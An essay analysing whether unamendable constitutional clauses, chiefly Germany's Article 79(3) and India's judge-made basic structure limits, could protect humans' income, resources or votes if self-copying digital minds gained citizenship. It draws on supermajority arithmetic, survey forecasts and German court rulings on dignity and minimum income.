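# Unamendable constitutional provisions as a way to protect human entitlements among digital minds

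## How copying minds could defeat constitutional majorities

An unamendable constitutional provision is one that the constitution's own amendment procedure cannot change. Germany's constitution expressly protects human dignity in this way. In India, no article sets such a limit, but judges have held that Parliament may not amend away the constitution's essential features. Lawyers mostly discuss these provisions as protection against would-be dictators and temporary majorities. Work on digital minds (minds that run on computer hardware) suggests another possible use. If such minds had political rights and moral status, meaning that their interests counted for their own sake, and if anyone with enough hardware could copy them, humans might become a small minority of citizens. Humans might then want unamendable provisions to protect certain entitlements, such as a minimum income or a share of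 property, from the majority.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) derive the problem from widely accepted principles: non-discriminatory transfer payments, political equality and reproductive liberty. Their first example is a universal basic income that a government introduces because AI has put people out of work. If fast-multiplying digital minds have at least as good a claim to it as humans do, an equal payment to everyone would have to shrink as the population grew, falling below what a human needs to live on and towards what a digital mind needs, which is probably far less. If the government paid according to benefit instead, the money would go to the minds that are cheap to run, since the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind going for a year. If digital minds formed an enormous majority, ordinary democratic principles would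 also entitle them to political control, and with it control over transfer payments and the system of property.

Electorates have always changed slowly, through births and migration. Digital minds are software, which can be copied exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it, and firms can keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it earn more than it costs. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of one human lifetime. A copy also starts out as an adult, so an owner who deletes one digital mind can immediately replace it with a fully developed mind of the newest version, whereas a human newborn can't vote for about eighteen years.

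Bostrom and Shulman later concluded in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of minds. This problem could arise even if the digital minds wanted nothing for themselves, because a company, party or government with money for hardware could manufacture the voters it needed.

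Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, had already reached the same conclusion from American constitutional law. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, imagines an artificial intelligence that announces it has become self-aware, a claim that nobody can discredit. Citing *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, a Supreme Court decision that calls procreation a basic civil right, it claims a right to copy itself, the only way it knows to reproduce. The copies then ask to be counted for representation in Congress, and eventually for a path to the vote. Calo calls this the "Copy or Vote Paradox". Granting both rights to a being that can copy itself indefinitely would overwhelm the system of government, so the state has to withhold one of them, though both look fundamental. Because seats in the House of Representatives are divided among the states by number of residents, including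 those who can't vote, the copies could shift power between states before any of them could vote. Two years later, in The Boston Globe's *robots need civil rights too* (2017), Calo asked whether an AI that can make 10 million copies of itself every second should get a vote for each one.

One reply is that a copy is not a new person and so adds no new vote. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a distinct person or a further instance of the original. The reply weakens with time, because two copies that lead different lives will develop different memories and interests. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that even two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one. A constitution could make an original share its vote with its copies, as Shulman and Bostrom mention, but a large enough majority could amend that rule.

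### How likely the scenario is

This problem would arise only if someone creates digital minds, states give them political rights, and copying stays cheap and lightly regulated. No digital mind votes anywhere today, and nobody has established that one exists. Calo himself wrote in 2015 that little in the literature gave him confidence that AI would approximate human intelligence in the foreseeable future.

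In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with backgrounds in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told respondents to consider only minds that can be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. The median estimates were a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% probability that someone will ever create one. The median probabilities that someone will have created one were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

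The groups in the sample disagreed considerably. The median estimate for 2040 was about 50% among digital minds researchers, about 50% among AI researchers and policy experts, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters, who numbered only seven. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important, because they recruited partly through digital minds research groups. The 40% figure is therefore closer to the opinion of people who already take the subject seriously than to a neutral estimate.

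Caviola and Saad asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answer was that digital minds would then take five years to reach the collective welfare capacity of one billion humans, and ten years to reach that of one trillion. Welfare capacity measures how much the minds can gain or lose in well-being rather than how many minds there are, so a few very large minds could supply much of it. Some respondents expected far slower growth. Excluding those who answered "never", the mean for a trillion was almost 500 years.

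Political rights for digital minds look less likely than digital minds themselves. The median respondent expected that, ten years after the first digital mind, 30% of citizens would favour civil rights for digital minds, such as self-ownership. Only a tenth of respondents expected a majority of citizens to favour them. Support for giving digital minds the vote could be lower still. But once a state has granted them the vote, they would take part in any decision to withdraw it.

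### The arithmetic of supermajorities

Many constitutions guard against passing majorities by requiring a supermajority for amendments: a share of votes above one half, such as two thirds or three quarters. How large a bloc of copies would that take? Let *b* be the number of voters who oppose a change and *n* the number in the bloc that wants it. The bloc's share of the vote is *n*/(*n* + *b*). Setting this equal to the required share *s* and solving for *n* gives

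*n* = *s*/(1 − *s*) × *b*.

The bloc needs two members for every opponent if *s* is two thirds, and 99 if *s* is 99%. If it starts out the same size as its opponents and grows by doubling, it needs log₂(*s*/(1 − *s*)) doublings. In the table, the opponents are all 8 billion living humans.

| Share required | Bloc members per opponent | Bloc needed against 8 billion | Doublings from equal numbers |
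|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 2 | 16 billion | 1 |
| Three quarters | 3 | 24 billion | 1.6 |
| 90% | 9 | 72 billion | 3.2 |
| 99% | 99 | 792 billion | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 999 | about 8 trillion | 10 |

As the threshold rises, the bloc column grows steeply but the doublings column hardly changes. Each extra nine in the threshold adds about 3.3 doublings. A single mind would need 33 doublings to match the human population, so requiring 99% instead of a bare majority would lengthen the whole process by a fifth. The delay this adds depends on the pace of copying. The medians of one billion after five years and one trillion after ten would imply a doubling about every six months if they described head count, though this is rough because they come from separate questions. At that pace, going from equal numbers to 99% would take a little over three years. At Calo's 10 million copies a second, which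 is more a figure of speech than a forecast, it would take less than a day.

Hardware would be the main limit on how many digital minds could run at once. Caviola and Saad report one line of reasoning that assumes a digital mind uses about as much computation as a human brain, roughly 10^15 operations per second. A trillion digital minds would then need 10^27 operations per second. On this reasoning, that much effective computing power might already exist when the first digital mind is created.

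The formula assumes that every copy votes the same way and every human votes against them. The bloc needs fewer copies if some humans join it, and more if some digital minds vote with the humans. If a fixed fraction *d* of the copies votes no, the yes share can never rise above 1 − *d*, however many copies there are, so the height of the threshold matters. With 30% of the copies dissenting, copying could never produce a three-quarters majority, and it would produce a two-thirds majority only at 160 billion copies instead of 16 billion. A high threshold therefore protects against a digital population with varied opinions, but it offers little protection against a faction that copies only its own supporters. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copying AIs whose goals make no reference to themselves yields a population of identically motivated agents.

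Only a unanimity rule would stop a bloc of copies from forcing through an amendment, since at *s* = 1 no finite bloc is large enough. But it would also give every voter a veto, including every copy, and would make the whole constitution practically impossible to amend, not just the articles that protect humans.

### Entrenchment, and the power it cannot bind

A supermajority rule is one form of entrenchment, which means making a legal rule harder to change than ordinary law, or impossible to change lawfully. A constitution can require a larger majority, a referendum, or delay and repeated votes, and can set a stricter procedure for some articles than for others. France's constitution of 1791 relied on delay, allowing no amendment for ten years and then only through a special Assembly of Revision, with the approval of three successive legislatures. Delay relies on the electorate at the end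 resembling the one at the start, but a population of digital minds that doubled every six months would grow about a million times larger in ten years.

*Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (Roznai 2017) describes unamendability as the extreme form of entrenchment. Lawyers call a provision that forbids amendment of named rules or principles an eternity clause. Where the text contains no such ban, judges may still find implied limits on amendments, as Indian judges did with the basic structure doctrine. A constitution's unamendable core is whatever its text or judges' decisions place beyond amendment. This core is attractive as a response to the copying problem because it has no voting threshold that copied minds could meet. The ban applies whether 51% or 99.9% of voters want the change.

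Unamendable provisions have become common. Roznai finds them in 17% of constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27% of those adopted between 1945 and 1988, and 53% of those adopted between 1989 and 2013. These figures don't measure how many of the clauses have ever stopped an amendment. They also include clauses on all kinds of subjects, some of which record a political bargain at the founding and have little to do with basic rights.

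It is hard to see how an unamendable clause could legally defeat a later amendment, because an amendment has the same rank as the rest of the constitution, and between rules of equal rank the later one normally prevails. Roznai answers that rank depends on who made each rule. He builds on Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès, a theorist of the French Revolution, who separated the power to make a constitution from the powers that a constitution creates. Constituent power is the power of a people to make or replace its constitution, and amending power is the power to change the constitution by the procedure it lays down. (Roznai calls these "primary" and "secondary" constituent power.) On his account, the people delegate the amending power to an organ of the state, which holds it much as a trustee holds property, for a purpose and on terms. The terms include express bans on amendment. They also include unwritten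 limits, since a mandate to amend the constitution does not cover destroying it or removing its basic principles. A clause made by the people therefore outranks an amendment made by their agent, even if the amendment is later.

The constitutional scholar Kemal Gözler, whom Roznai discusses, rejects this ranking. He argues that constitutional norms may differ in moral weight but do not form a legal hierarchy, because none of them derives its validity from another. Most eternity clauses also do not explicitly protect themselves, so a legislature can repeal the clause first and then the rule it protected. In 1989 Portugal amended the unamendable provision of its 1976 constitution to remove collective ownership of the means of production from the protected list, and nobody asked the court to review the change. Roznai regards this two-step method as a fraud on the constitution and wants every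 eternity clause read as protecting itself. Drafters could avoid the problem by stating this in the clause.

On Roznai's theory, unamendable provisions bind only the amending power, so no drafting can stop the people, acting in their constituent capacity, from replacing the whole constitution. He writes that such provisions "invite" them to do so when they want the protected rule gone. If digital minds are citizens, they are part of the people. A bloc of 792 billion in a population of 800 billion could then plausibly claim to act as the people in making a new constitution outside the terms of the old one.

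*On Yaniv Roznai’s Theory of Substantive Unamendability* (2017), a review of Roznai's book that does not discuss digital minds, objects that no mechanism exists for calling the constituent power into action and that Roznai needs a fuller account of who "the people" are and how they act together. The people who supposedly set the limits are also constantly changing, so it is doubtful that the founders' intentions can still be attributed to them. Copying digital minds could bring about within a few years a turnover that takes generations among humans.

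Another part of Roznai's theory would work against humans. He places amending procedures on a spectrum, and would hold amendments made by governmental bodies alone to stricter requirements than amendments with a popular element such as a referendum, because a referendum comes closer to the people's own constituent power. In an electorate full of copies, the bloc would control a referendum more completely than any other amending procedure.

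According to Roznai, the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen saw no reason why a norm could not validly forbid its own repeal, but thought that the prohibition could not save a norm that had ceased to be effective. An eternity clause lasts, at best, as long as the constitution that contains it. Bostrom and Shulman give a reason to expect constitutions to fail more often. If wars, revolutions and expropriations continue at their historical intervals, but on digital rather than biological timescales, a human being would have to survive an implausibly large number of them in a normal lifespan.

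### Three kinds of human entitlement

A human entitlement here means a right, share of resources or political power that a constitution guarantees to biological human beings. Its form affects how much the majority gives up by honouring it, and therefore how tempted the majority will be to remove it. Bostrom and Shulman very tentatively suggest three levels: a fantastically good life for everybody, at least one quadrillionth of the resources of the accessible universe for everybody, and control of a significant fraction of all resources, such as 10%, for existing humanity as a whole. They consider the case for each level weaker than the case for the one before.

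Guaranteeing everybody a good life means setting a minimum for each person, based on need. If only humans hold this guarantee and their numbers stay level, it takes a shrinking share of a growing economy, so a digital majority might hardly notice the expense. But if digital minds ask for the same guarantee on equal terms, it again becomes a basic income that no budget can fund.

A fixed share of resources grows with the economy, but the shares under discussion differ enormously. A quadrillionth each for 8 billion people comes to 0.0008% of the total. In their earlier paper, Shulman and Bostrom considered giving humans 0.01% and the rest to digital minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can. They argued that someone who cares only about total well-being would find this split about 99.99% as good as giving those minds everything. From an ordinary human perspective,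 it might be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because such a world would be so rich. The 10% figure is a thousand times larger, so the majority would gain far more by taking it. With 792 billion digital minds in existence, it would give each human eleven times the resources of each digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom say that it is easier to describe a division both sides could be content with than to find an arrangement that stably prevents one side from trampling the other afterwards.

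The last kind is a fixed share of political power, such as a guaranteed portion of votes or of seats in a legislature, which could protect the other entitlements. Under a two-thirds rule, humans who kept just over a third of the votes and cast them together could block any amendment, however many copies anyone made. But this would make citizens openly unequal. If 8 billion humans held a third of the votes and 792 billion digital minds held the rest, each human vote would be worth about fifty digital ones. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds of equal moral status would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy, and the comparison is hardest to reject when the votes themselves are unequal. A minimum or a share of resources leaves every vote equal, but humans would then depend on judges, or on the majority's restraint, to uphold it.

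## Germany: human dignity placed beyond amendment

Garlicki and Roznai (2019), in *Introduction*, call Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, perhaps the most famous eternity clause. It protects human dignity from amendment, and the Federal Constitutional Court has derived a right to a minimum income from dignity. That brings the clause closer than most eternity clauses to what humans might want if digital minds outnumbered them. The Court has also ruled several times on how much the clause forbids, and has usually read it more narrowly than its wording suggests.

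### What the clause covers

Amending the Basic Law requires two thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. German politicians have reached these majorities more than sixty times, including in 2025, when they added a power to borrow up to 500 billion euros for infrastructure.

Article 79(3) takes certain subjects out of this procedure. In the translation on the legislation database Legislationline, amendments are inadmissible if they affect "the division of the Federation into Länder" (federal states). This guarantees that there will be Länder, but not that any particular one will survive. Elsewhere, the Basic Law allows Länder to merge and their boundaries to change. The clause also protects the Länder's "participation in principle in the legislative process". The words "in principle"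 leave the form of participation open, so an amendment could cut the Bundesrat's powers as long as the Länder kept a real part in making federal law.

The last item the clause protects is "the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20". This refers to those two articles only, though people sometimes misread it as Articles 1 to 20, which would cover the whole catalogue of basic rights. The *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), as reproduced by the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF), makes human dignity inviolable in Article 1 and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. Article 1 also acknowledges human rights and makes the basic rights binding on the state. Article 20 describes Germany as a democratic and social federal state, derives all state authority from the people, and binds the legislature to the constitution and the other branches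 to law and justice. The clause does not mention the articles in between, which contain the rights to life, equality, free speech, the home and property. The Court treats these rights as unamendable only to the extent that respect for human dignity requires them.

The right of asylum shows how far Parliament can cut back a constitutional right even though human dignity is beyond amendment. The Basic Law of 1949 gave the right to everyone persecuted on political grounds. In 1993 Parliament amended the article so that nobody who enters from a European Community member state or another safe country can invoke it. This excludes anyone who arrives by land, and the people who lost most from the change had no vote in Germany. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in 1996 and added that Parliament could abolish the right altogether.

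Under Article 19(2), the state may "in no case" affect the essence of a basic right. The Court held in 2004 that this binds only the ordinary legislature, according to the summary in the German criminal law journal HRR-Strafrecht. Article 19(2) therefore does not prevent a constitutional amendment from affecting that essence, as a second eternity clause would.

Most German constitutional lawyers read Article 79(3) as protecting itself, although it does not list itself among the protected provisions. This reading rules out the two-step repeal that Portugal used. Most also hold that Parliament cannot extend this protection to new provisions. In 1968 Parliament added to Article 20 a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order. On the usual view, a later Parliament could remove that right, because an amending body cannot bind its successors more tightly than the founders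 bound it. If that is correct, Germany could not use an amendment to give human entitlements this protection once digital minds appeared. It would have to derive them from principles already in Articles 1 and 20, or adopt a new constitution.

### Why the drafters adopted it

The Weimar constitution of 1919 allowed the Reichstag to amend it by a two-thirds majority, and most of its commentators thought that such a majority could change anything. The Reichstag could also pass a special statute that overrode the constitution without altering its text, so nobody reading the document could tell which parts still applied. In March 1933 the Reichstag used this power to pass the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws on its own, including laws contrary to the constitution. The police had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, so they could not vote against it,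 and stormtroopers stood in the chamber. But the Act had the outward form of a constitutional amendment, and officials and judges who wanted a reason to obey could cite that.

In August 1948 a committee of experts met at Herrenchiemsee in Bavaria to draft a constitution, and proposed forbidding any amendment that would abolish the free and democratic basic order. The Parliamentary Council, the assembly that then wrote the Basic Law, replaced this wording with references to specific articles and to the position of the Länder. The Western occupying powers had asked for a federal constitution that guaranteed individual rights, which helps explain why federalism is protected alongside human dignity. Article 79(1) also required every amendment to change the text expressly, which Weimar practice had not.

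The drafters meant the clause to take away a revolution's "mask of legality", as they put it in their debates, so that anyone who destroyed the constitution would have to break it openly. They did not expect it to stop a revolution. In *The Eternity Clause*, Preuss (2019) uses the same image and reports the lawyers Fox and Nolte's speculation that Hitler might have failed if forced to violate such a clause openly. This may be too hopeful, since by March 1933 he controlled the police and had suspended basic rights by emergency decree, and few judges showed any wish to resist him. Such a clause helps only if enough officials would refuse an order they could see was illegal. In a state run largely by digital minds, many of those officials might be copies of the minds giving the orders.

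The Preamble attributes the Basic Law to the German people "in the exercise of their constituent power". But the parliaments of the Länder ratified the text in one week of May 1949 without a referendum, and the people of the Soviet zone took no part. Roznai's argument for ranking eternity clauses above amendments relies on an act of the people, and in its best-known example the people's involvement was rather limited.

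### Four attacks on amendments and treaties

The Court first had to interpret Article 79(3) closely in a case about secret surveillance. A 1968 amendment to Article 10, which protects letters and telephone calls, let the legislature exempt the state from ever telling people it had monitored them, and replace their access to the courts with review by bodies that Parliament appointed. The state of Hesse asked the Court to strike the amendment down, citing human dignity, the right to complete legal protection and the separation of powers (Federal Constitutional Court, 1970).

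Five of the eight judges upheld the amendment. They reasoned that Article 79(3) exists to stop a legislature from abolishing the substance of the constitutional order by formally legal means, and that judges should read it narrowly because it is an exception. In their view, an amendment does not "affect" a principle if it respects the principle in general and modifies it only for a special situation and for evidently good reasons. They also thought that treating someone as an object violates dignity only if it calls into question their standing as a subject or shows contempt for their worth, since the law treats people as objects all the time.

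The majority then read conditions into the amendment that its wording did not contain. *Klass and Others v. Germany*, the European Court of Human Rights' later judgment on the same surveillance, records that the statute carrying out the amendment was void in so far as it ruled out telling people they had been under surveillance even when this could no longer endanger the surveillance's purpose. Geller, v. Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970) dissented, arguing that a court cannot rescue an amendment by interpreting it in harmony with the constitution when the amendment's own validity is in question. The court has to take the wording as it stands, and in their view the wording was plain and the amendment void. According to Jungle World, a German weekly, they were the first judges to use a new right to publish a dissent, and von Schlabrendorff was one of the few survivors of the 1944 plot against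 Hitler.

The land reform case of 1991 concerned estates in the Soviet zone of Germany. From 1945, the Soviet military administration and the German Communist Party took large estates there without compensation as part of a land reform (Federal Constitutional Court, 2004). The treaty that reunified Germany in 1990 let these expropriations stand, and an amendment to the Basic Law declared this provision valid. Stewart (2017), in *“Land Reform” Decision*, reports that fourteen German citizens challenged the rule, under which former owners could receive money but not their land.

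This time the Court held that Article 79(3) lets Parliament modify the particular forms that the protected principles take in the Basic Law, if it has proper reasons. The Article protects other basic rights only as far as an order based on human dignity requires them. The expropriations predated the Basic Law and were the responsibility of the occupying power, so the German state did not have to undo them. The Court also accepted that the Soviet Union had demanded that they stand, as German History in Documents and Images' *The Federal Constitutional Court Rules on Expropriations* (1991) records. It rejected the complaints but required some compensation, because other East German owners were getting their property back.

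This case was unusual because it involved a foreign power and an old injustice, and it does not establish that Parliament may abolish everyone's property by constitutional amendment. But it suggests that a human share of resources would be poorly protected in Germany if it rested on property law alone. A majority could take most of that share for a plausible public purpose, leave its owners enough to live on, and argue that it had not violated their dignity.

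In 1998 Parliament amended Article 13, on the privacy of the home, so that the police could bug homes when investigating especially serious crimes. A former justice minister, Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, and a former interior minister, Gerhart Baum, were among those who challenged the amendment. The Court held that the state may not intrude on a core of private life, such as intimate conversation with close relatives, even to solve the gravest crimes, and that this protection may not be balanced against public security. *The Decision of the Bundesverfassungsgericht of March 3, 2004 Concerning Acoustic Surveillance* reports that the Court nevertheless upheld the amendment in 2004, again by reading the limit into it, but found some of the rules in the Code of Criminal Procedure unconstitutional. Two judges dissented for much the same reason as the dissenters of 1970, arguing that an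 amendment violates Article 79(3) if it is acceptable only with a condition that Parliament left out.

The fourth challenge was to the Treaty of Lisbon, which reorganised the European Union. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 30 June 2009* (2009), the Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the German act approving the treaty, an amendment to three articles of the Basic Law, and a statute on Parliament's role in European decisions. It let individual citizens bring complaints based on their right to vote, reasoning that a vote means little if the elected parliament has given its powers away. It also asked whether the treaty violated the "identity of the constitution", which it equated with the principles in Article 79(3). The court upheld the approval act and the amendment but found the statute unconstitutional because it gave the two chambers too little say. Germany could not complete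 ratification until Parliament had improved the statute.

The judges' language was stronger than the result of the case. They called Article 79(3) "an insurmountable boundary to any future political development" and refused to balance the principle of democracy against other interests. They also claimed the power to declare European law inapplicable in Germany if it violated the country's constitutional identity, and held that only the people, and no German institution, may take the country into a European federal state.

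Some passages of the judgment bear on copied voters, although it was not written with them in mind. The Court derived the equal right to take part in public authority from human dignity. It also described democracy as a system in which the losing side remains an opposition with a chance of becoming the majority, and in which citizens do not face a power they can neither escape nor determine. Humans could argue that a party which manufactures its own voters permanently removes that chance, and that a law permitting it therefore violates the unamendable core. This argument is stronger when a faction copies only its own supporters. In other cases, one could reply that the chance belongs to opinions rather than groups, since humans who could never outnumber digital minds might still persuade them.

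The Court has never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3), in these cases or any other. In the surveillance cases, it left the amendment in place but added a limit based on dignity, which still restricted what the police could do under the statutes. It is hard to know how many amendments the clause has deterred politicians from proposing. The method suits a state whose legislature accepts correction. Because the test allows modifications for good reasons, it would let a majority remove an entitlement gradually, one modification at a time. Much would also depend on the judges, whom politicians elect, as the 2025 dispute over a nominee's views on dignity showed.

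### A minimum that the legislature may set but not abolish

The Basic Law contains no article on minimum income, but the Court derived a right to one in a February 2010 judgment on Hartz IV, the benefits Parliament had introduced in 2005 for unemployed people and their families. A single adult received 345 euros a month plus housing costs, and a child under fourteen received 60% of the 345 euros. Several families argued that they could not live decently on these amounts.

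The Court read the duty to protect human dignity in Article 1 together with the social state principle in Article 20, and derived a right of every person in need to what is indispensable for physical existence and for a minimum of participation in social, cultural and political life. Physical existence includes food, clothing, household goods, housing, heating, hygiene and health. The right includes participation because human beings necessarily live in relation to others. It must be an individual legal claim, so that nobody depends on charity or an official's goodwill.

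Parliament can't take the right away, but it must decide how much the right entitles people to. It may provide this as money, goods or services, and it must adjust the amount to the country's development and living conditions. The Court rejects the amount only if it is evidently too low. It reviews the method more strictly. Parliament must identify all the necessary expenses and calculate them openly, using reliable figures and a consistent procedure.

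The Court found that the 345-euro rate had been calculated improperly, though it did not find the amount evidently too low. Officials had made deductions they couldn't justify from survey figures on what poor households spend. They had also set the children's rate without examining what children need, and had left out the cost of school. Parliament had until the end of the year to recalculate. This was the best-known case on a right that no legislature may abolish, and it led to a new rate for a single adult of 364 euros, about 1.4% more than the 359 euros people were getting by then.

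The guarantee of human dignity had a greater effect in July 2012, when the Constitutional Court ruled on benefits for asylum seekers. A separate law set these benefits, and Parliament had not raised them since 1993, although prices had risen by around 30%. An adult got about 225 euros a month. The Court held that this was evidently insufficient and ordered higher payments without waiting for a new statute. The right to a dignified minimum standard of living belongs to everyone living in Germany, regardless of nationality. The government had defended low rates partly as a way to avoid attracting migrants, but the Court answered that migration policy cannot reduce human dignity. Nobody had negotiated this protection for asylum seekers, who had no votes to offer in return. The case is therefore more promising for humans outnumbered by digital minds than any of the surveillance cases.

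Parliament has kept some power over the benefit's conditions. In 2019 the Court allowed a 30% cut for recipients who refuse without good reason to take steps towards finding work, but rejected the cuts of 60% and more then in the law.

An amendment probably could not abolish the minimum, because both of its sources are principles that Article 79(3) protects. The Court has not had to decide this, since every case so far concerned ordinary statutes. The outcome would be harder to predict for an amendment that capped the minimum or changed its form, because the 1970 test is narrow.

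In a country with many digital citizens, the guarantee would probably be weakest in how the minimum is calculated. Since 2011 the German benefit rate for a single adult has been based on the spending of the poorest 15% of single-person households that do not live on benefits. If statisticians counted digital minds as households, most of that group might be minds that spend almost nothing except on computing, which would lower the rate for humans. Human claimants could reply that the Court requires the calculation to reflect actual needs, which for humans include food. That argument would be strong for physical survival but weaker for the social part of the minimum, which depends on what is normal in the surrounding society. The guarantee also does not include a share of national income.

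### Who holds human dignity

In January 2017 the Court ruled on an application to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party that wanted a state for ethnic Germans. The Court found the party's aims incompatible with human dignity but declined to ban it because it thought the NPD too weak to achieve them. It stated that dignity is equal for everyone and rests solely on membership of the human species, not on origin, race, age or sex. A political programme that gives people a lower legal status because of their ethnic descent therefore denies their dignity, and the Basic Law does not recognise a concept of the people based only on descent.

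Taken literally, this phrase excludes digital minds, however intelligent or sensitive, because they do not belong to the human species. A human minimum would then belong to humans alone. The phrase also fits the Court's earlier decisions. In its first abortion judgment, in 1975, the Court held that dignity belongs to human life wherever it exists, whether or not the bearer is aware of it. Because the Court tied dignity to the species, infants and people with severe dementia do not have to qualify for it.

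But in 2017 the judges were responding to a party that wanted to exclude some human beings, and nobody had asked them about other kinds of mind. The Herrenchiemsee draft of 1948 began with the statement that the state exists for the sake of man, and not man for the sake of the state, which contrasts man with the state. Either text can hardly be read as a deliberate decision against minds that its writers had not imagined.

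Another reading grounds dignity in the capacity for self-determination. The Federal Constitutional Court has often described the human being, in largely Kantian terms, as one who can determine his or her own life in freedom, and its Lisbon judgment based the whole constitutional order on the dignity and self-determination of the individual. If this capacity is what calls for respect, a digital mind that has it should get the same respect. Supporters of this reading need not deny the dignity of infants, because they can treat either membership of the species or the capacity as sufficient. However, the word "solely" in the NPD judgment rules out a second route to dignity, unless the Court limits that sentence to disputes between humans.

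A mind made by scanning a human brain would be harder to classify. The species test might exclude it because it would have no human body. But it might also remember a human childhood and claim to be the same person as before. If a court accepted that claim and still denied the mind protection, the court would have to explain how someone could lose an inviolable dignity by changing the material their mind runs on.

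Article 19(3) of the Basic Law extends basic rights to companies and other legal persons where the nature of the right permits, so a company can own property and sue, but it has no dignity. Article 20a obliges the state to protect animals without giving them rights. Parliament could give digital minds either status. It could also amend the Basic Law to recognise their dignity expressly, which would not obviously affect the principle of dignity for humans. But if Parliament cannot add to the unamendable core, a later Parliament could withdraw that recognition by the same procedure, though it could not withdraw the protection of human dignity.

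These readings have opposite effects on a plan to protect humans. If digital minds hold dignity, each of them can claim the minimum, which raises the cost problem discussed under "Which designs would protect humans from a digital majority". Each digital citizen could also claim the equal participation that the Court derives from dignity, so a rule giving human votes extra weight could be challenged under Article 79(3). The reasoning of the NPD judgment would then apply to humans who claimed a higher legal status by descent. If only humans hold dignity, only they can claim the minimum, and the objection to unequal votes is weaker. It would still have some basis, since the Court also bases equal voting on the principle of democracy in Article 20, and that principle refers to citizens.

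### Replacing the Basic Law

Under Article 146, its last article, the Basic Law "shall cease to apply" on the day when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. The drafters of 1949 regarded their work as provisional and had reunification in mind. According to the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Constitution of the Federal Republic of Germany*, the two governments instead chose in 1990 to have East Germany join the Federal Republic. Parliament kept Article 146 but added a clause stating that the Basic Law now applies to the entire German people.

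Lawyers have argued ever since about whether Article 79(3) limits a constitution adopted in this way. Those who believe it does note that Article 146 got its present wording from an amendment. An amending legislature may not touch human dignity, so it cannot authorise anyone else to do so. On this view, Article 146 allows a new constitution, but that constitution must keep the protected principles. Their opponents reply that Article 146 only acknowledges the people's constituent power, which existed before the Basic Law and produced it, and that Article 79(3) by its own words restricts "amendments to this Basic Law". Some scholars have also held that Article 146 lost its purpose with reunification.

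In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court left open whether dignity, freedom and equality, as universal values, bind even the constituent power when the people adopt a new constitution in legal continuity with the old one. Such a limit would be a stronger guarantee than Article 79(3), but less useful to humans who want a privileged position, because it is difficult to reserve universal values for one kind of mind.

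Article 146 lays down no procedure, so it does not settle who may call a vote, whether there must be an elected assembly or what majority is enough. It also does not define "the German people". In 1990 the Court struck down laws giving foreigners the vote in local elections, holding that the people from whom state authority derives are the German citizens. It added that Parliament could respond to a changing population by changing citizenship law, which takes only an ordinary statute. A simple majority in Parliament could therefore make digital minds citizens, and so part of the people who can replace the constitution, without passing an amendment that Article 79(3) could forbid.

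Preuss, writing about the similar Czech clause, expects that anyone who wanted to remove it would in practice replace the whole constitution rather than repeal the clause. Garlicki and Roznai cite the constitutional lawyer Gábor Halmai, who argues that no eternity clause would have prevented the new Hungarian government from adopting a new constitution. If a digital majority did this in Germany, the Court could still rule that the new constitution violated human dignity, but only until it took effect. After that, the Court would have only the powers the new constitution gave it.

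## India: limits on amendment found by judges

India's constitution, in force since January 1950, has no eternity clause. Under Article 368, Parliament can amend it if two thirds of the members voting in each house agree and they make up more than half of that house's membership. For some subjects, half of the state legislatures must agree too. Between 1967 and 1980, the Supreme Court developed limits on this power in cases that began with landowners trying to keep their land. Because these limits were not written in the constitution, Parliament couldn't repeal them the way Portugal repealed part of its clause, and judges could apply them to dangers the drafters had not foreseen. But being unwritten also makes it hard to know in advance what they protect.

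### Landowners and the right to property

The constitution made property a fundamental right, but the new government had promised to break up the great estates. After the High Court at Patna held Bihar's land reform law unconstitutional, Parliament passed the First Amendment in 1951, which added the Ninth Schedule, a list of laws that no court could hold void for violating fundamental rights. The first thirteen laws all dealt with land reform. By 1995 the list had 284 entries, many unrelated to land, according to the Supreme Court of India's *I.R. Goelho (Dead) By LRs v. State of Tamil Nadu & Ors* (2007, usually spelled *Coelho*).

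Article 13 of India's constitution forbids the state to make any law that takes away or abridges fundamental rights. The Supreme Court of India upheld the First Amendment because it read this ban as covering ordinary laws and not constitutional amendments. When landowners brought another challenge in 1964, the Court said that accepting their argument would put the earlier amendments, and many decisions that relied on them, in serious jeopardy. But one of the judges, J.R. Mudholkar, asked whether changing a basic feature of the constitution would be an amendment or "rewriting a part of the Constitution".

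Dietrich Conrad, a law scholar from Heidelberg, brought the German experience to India in 1965 with a lecture in Banaras on implied limits to the amending power. He asked whether two thirds of Parliament could abolish the right to life, or whether a ruling party that saw its majority shrinking could give the amending power to the president, who would act on the prime minister's advice. Lawyers for the landowners used his argument in the next major case.

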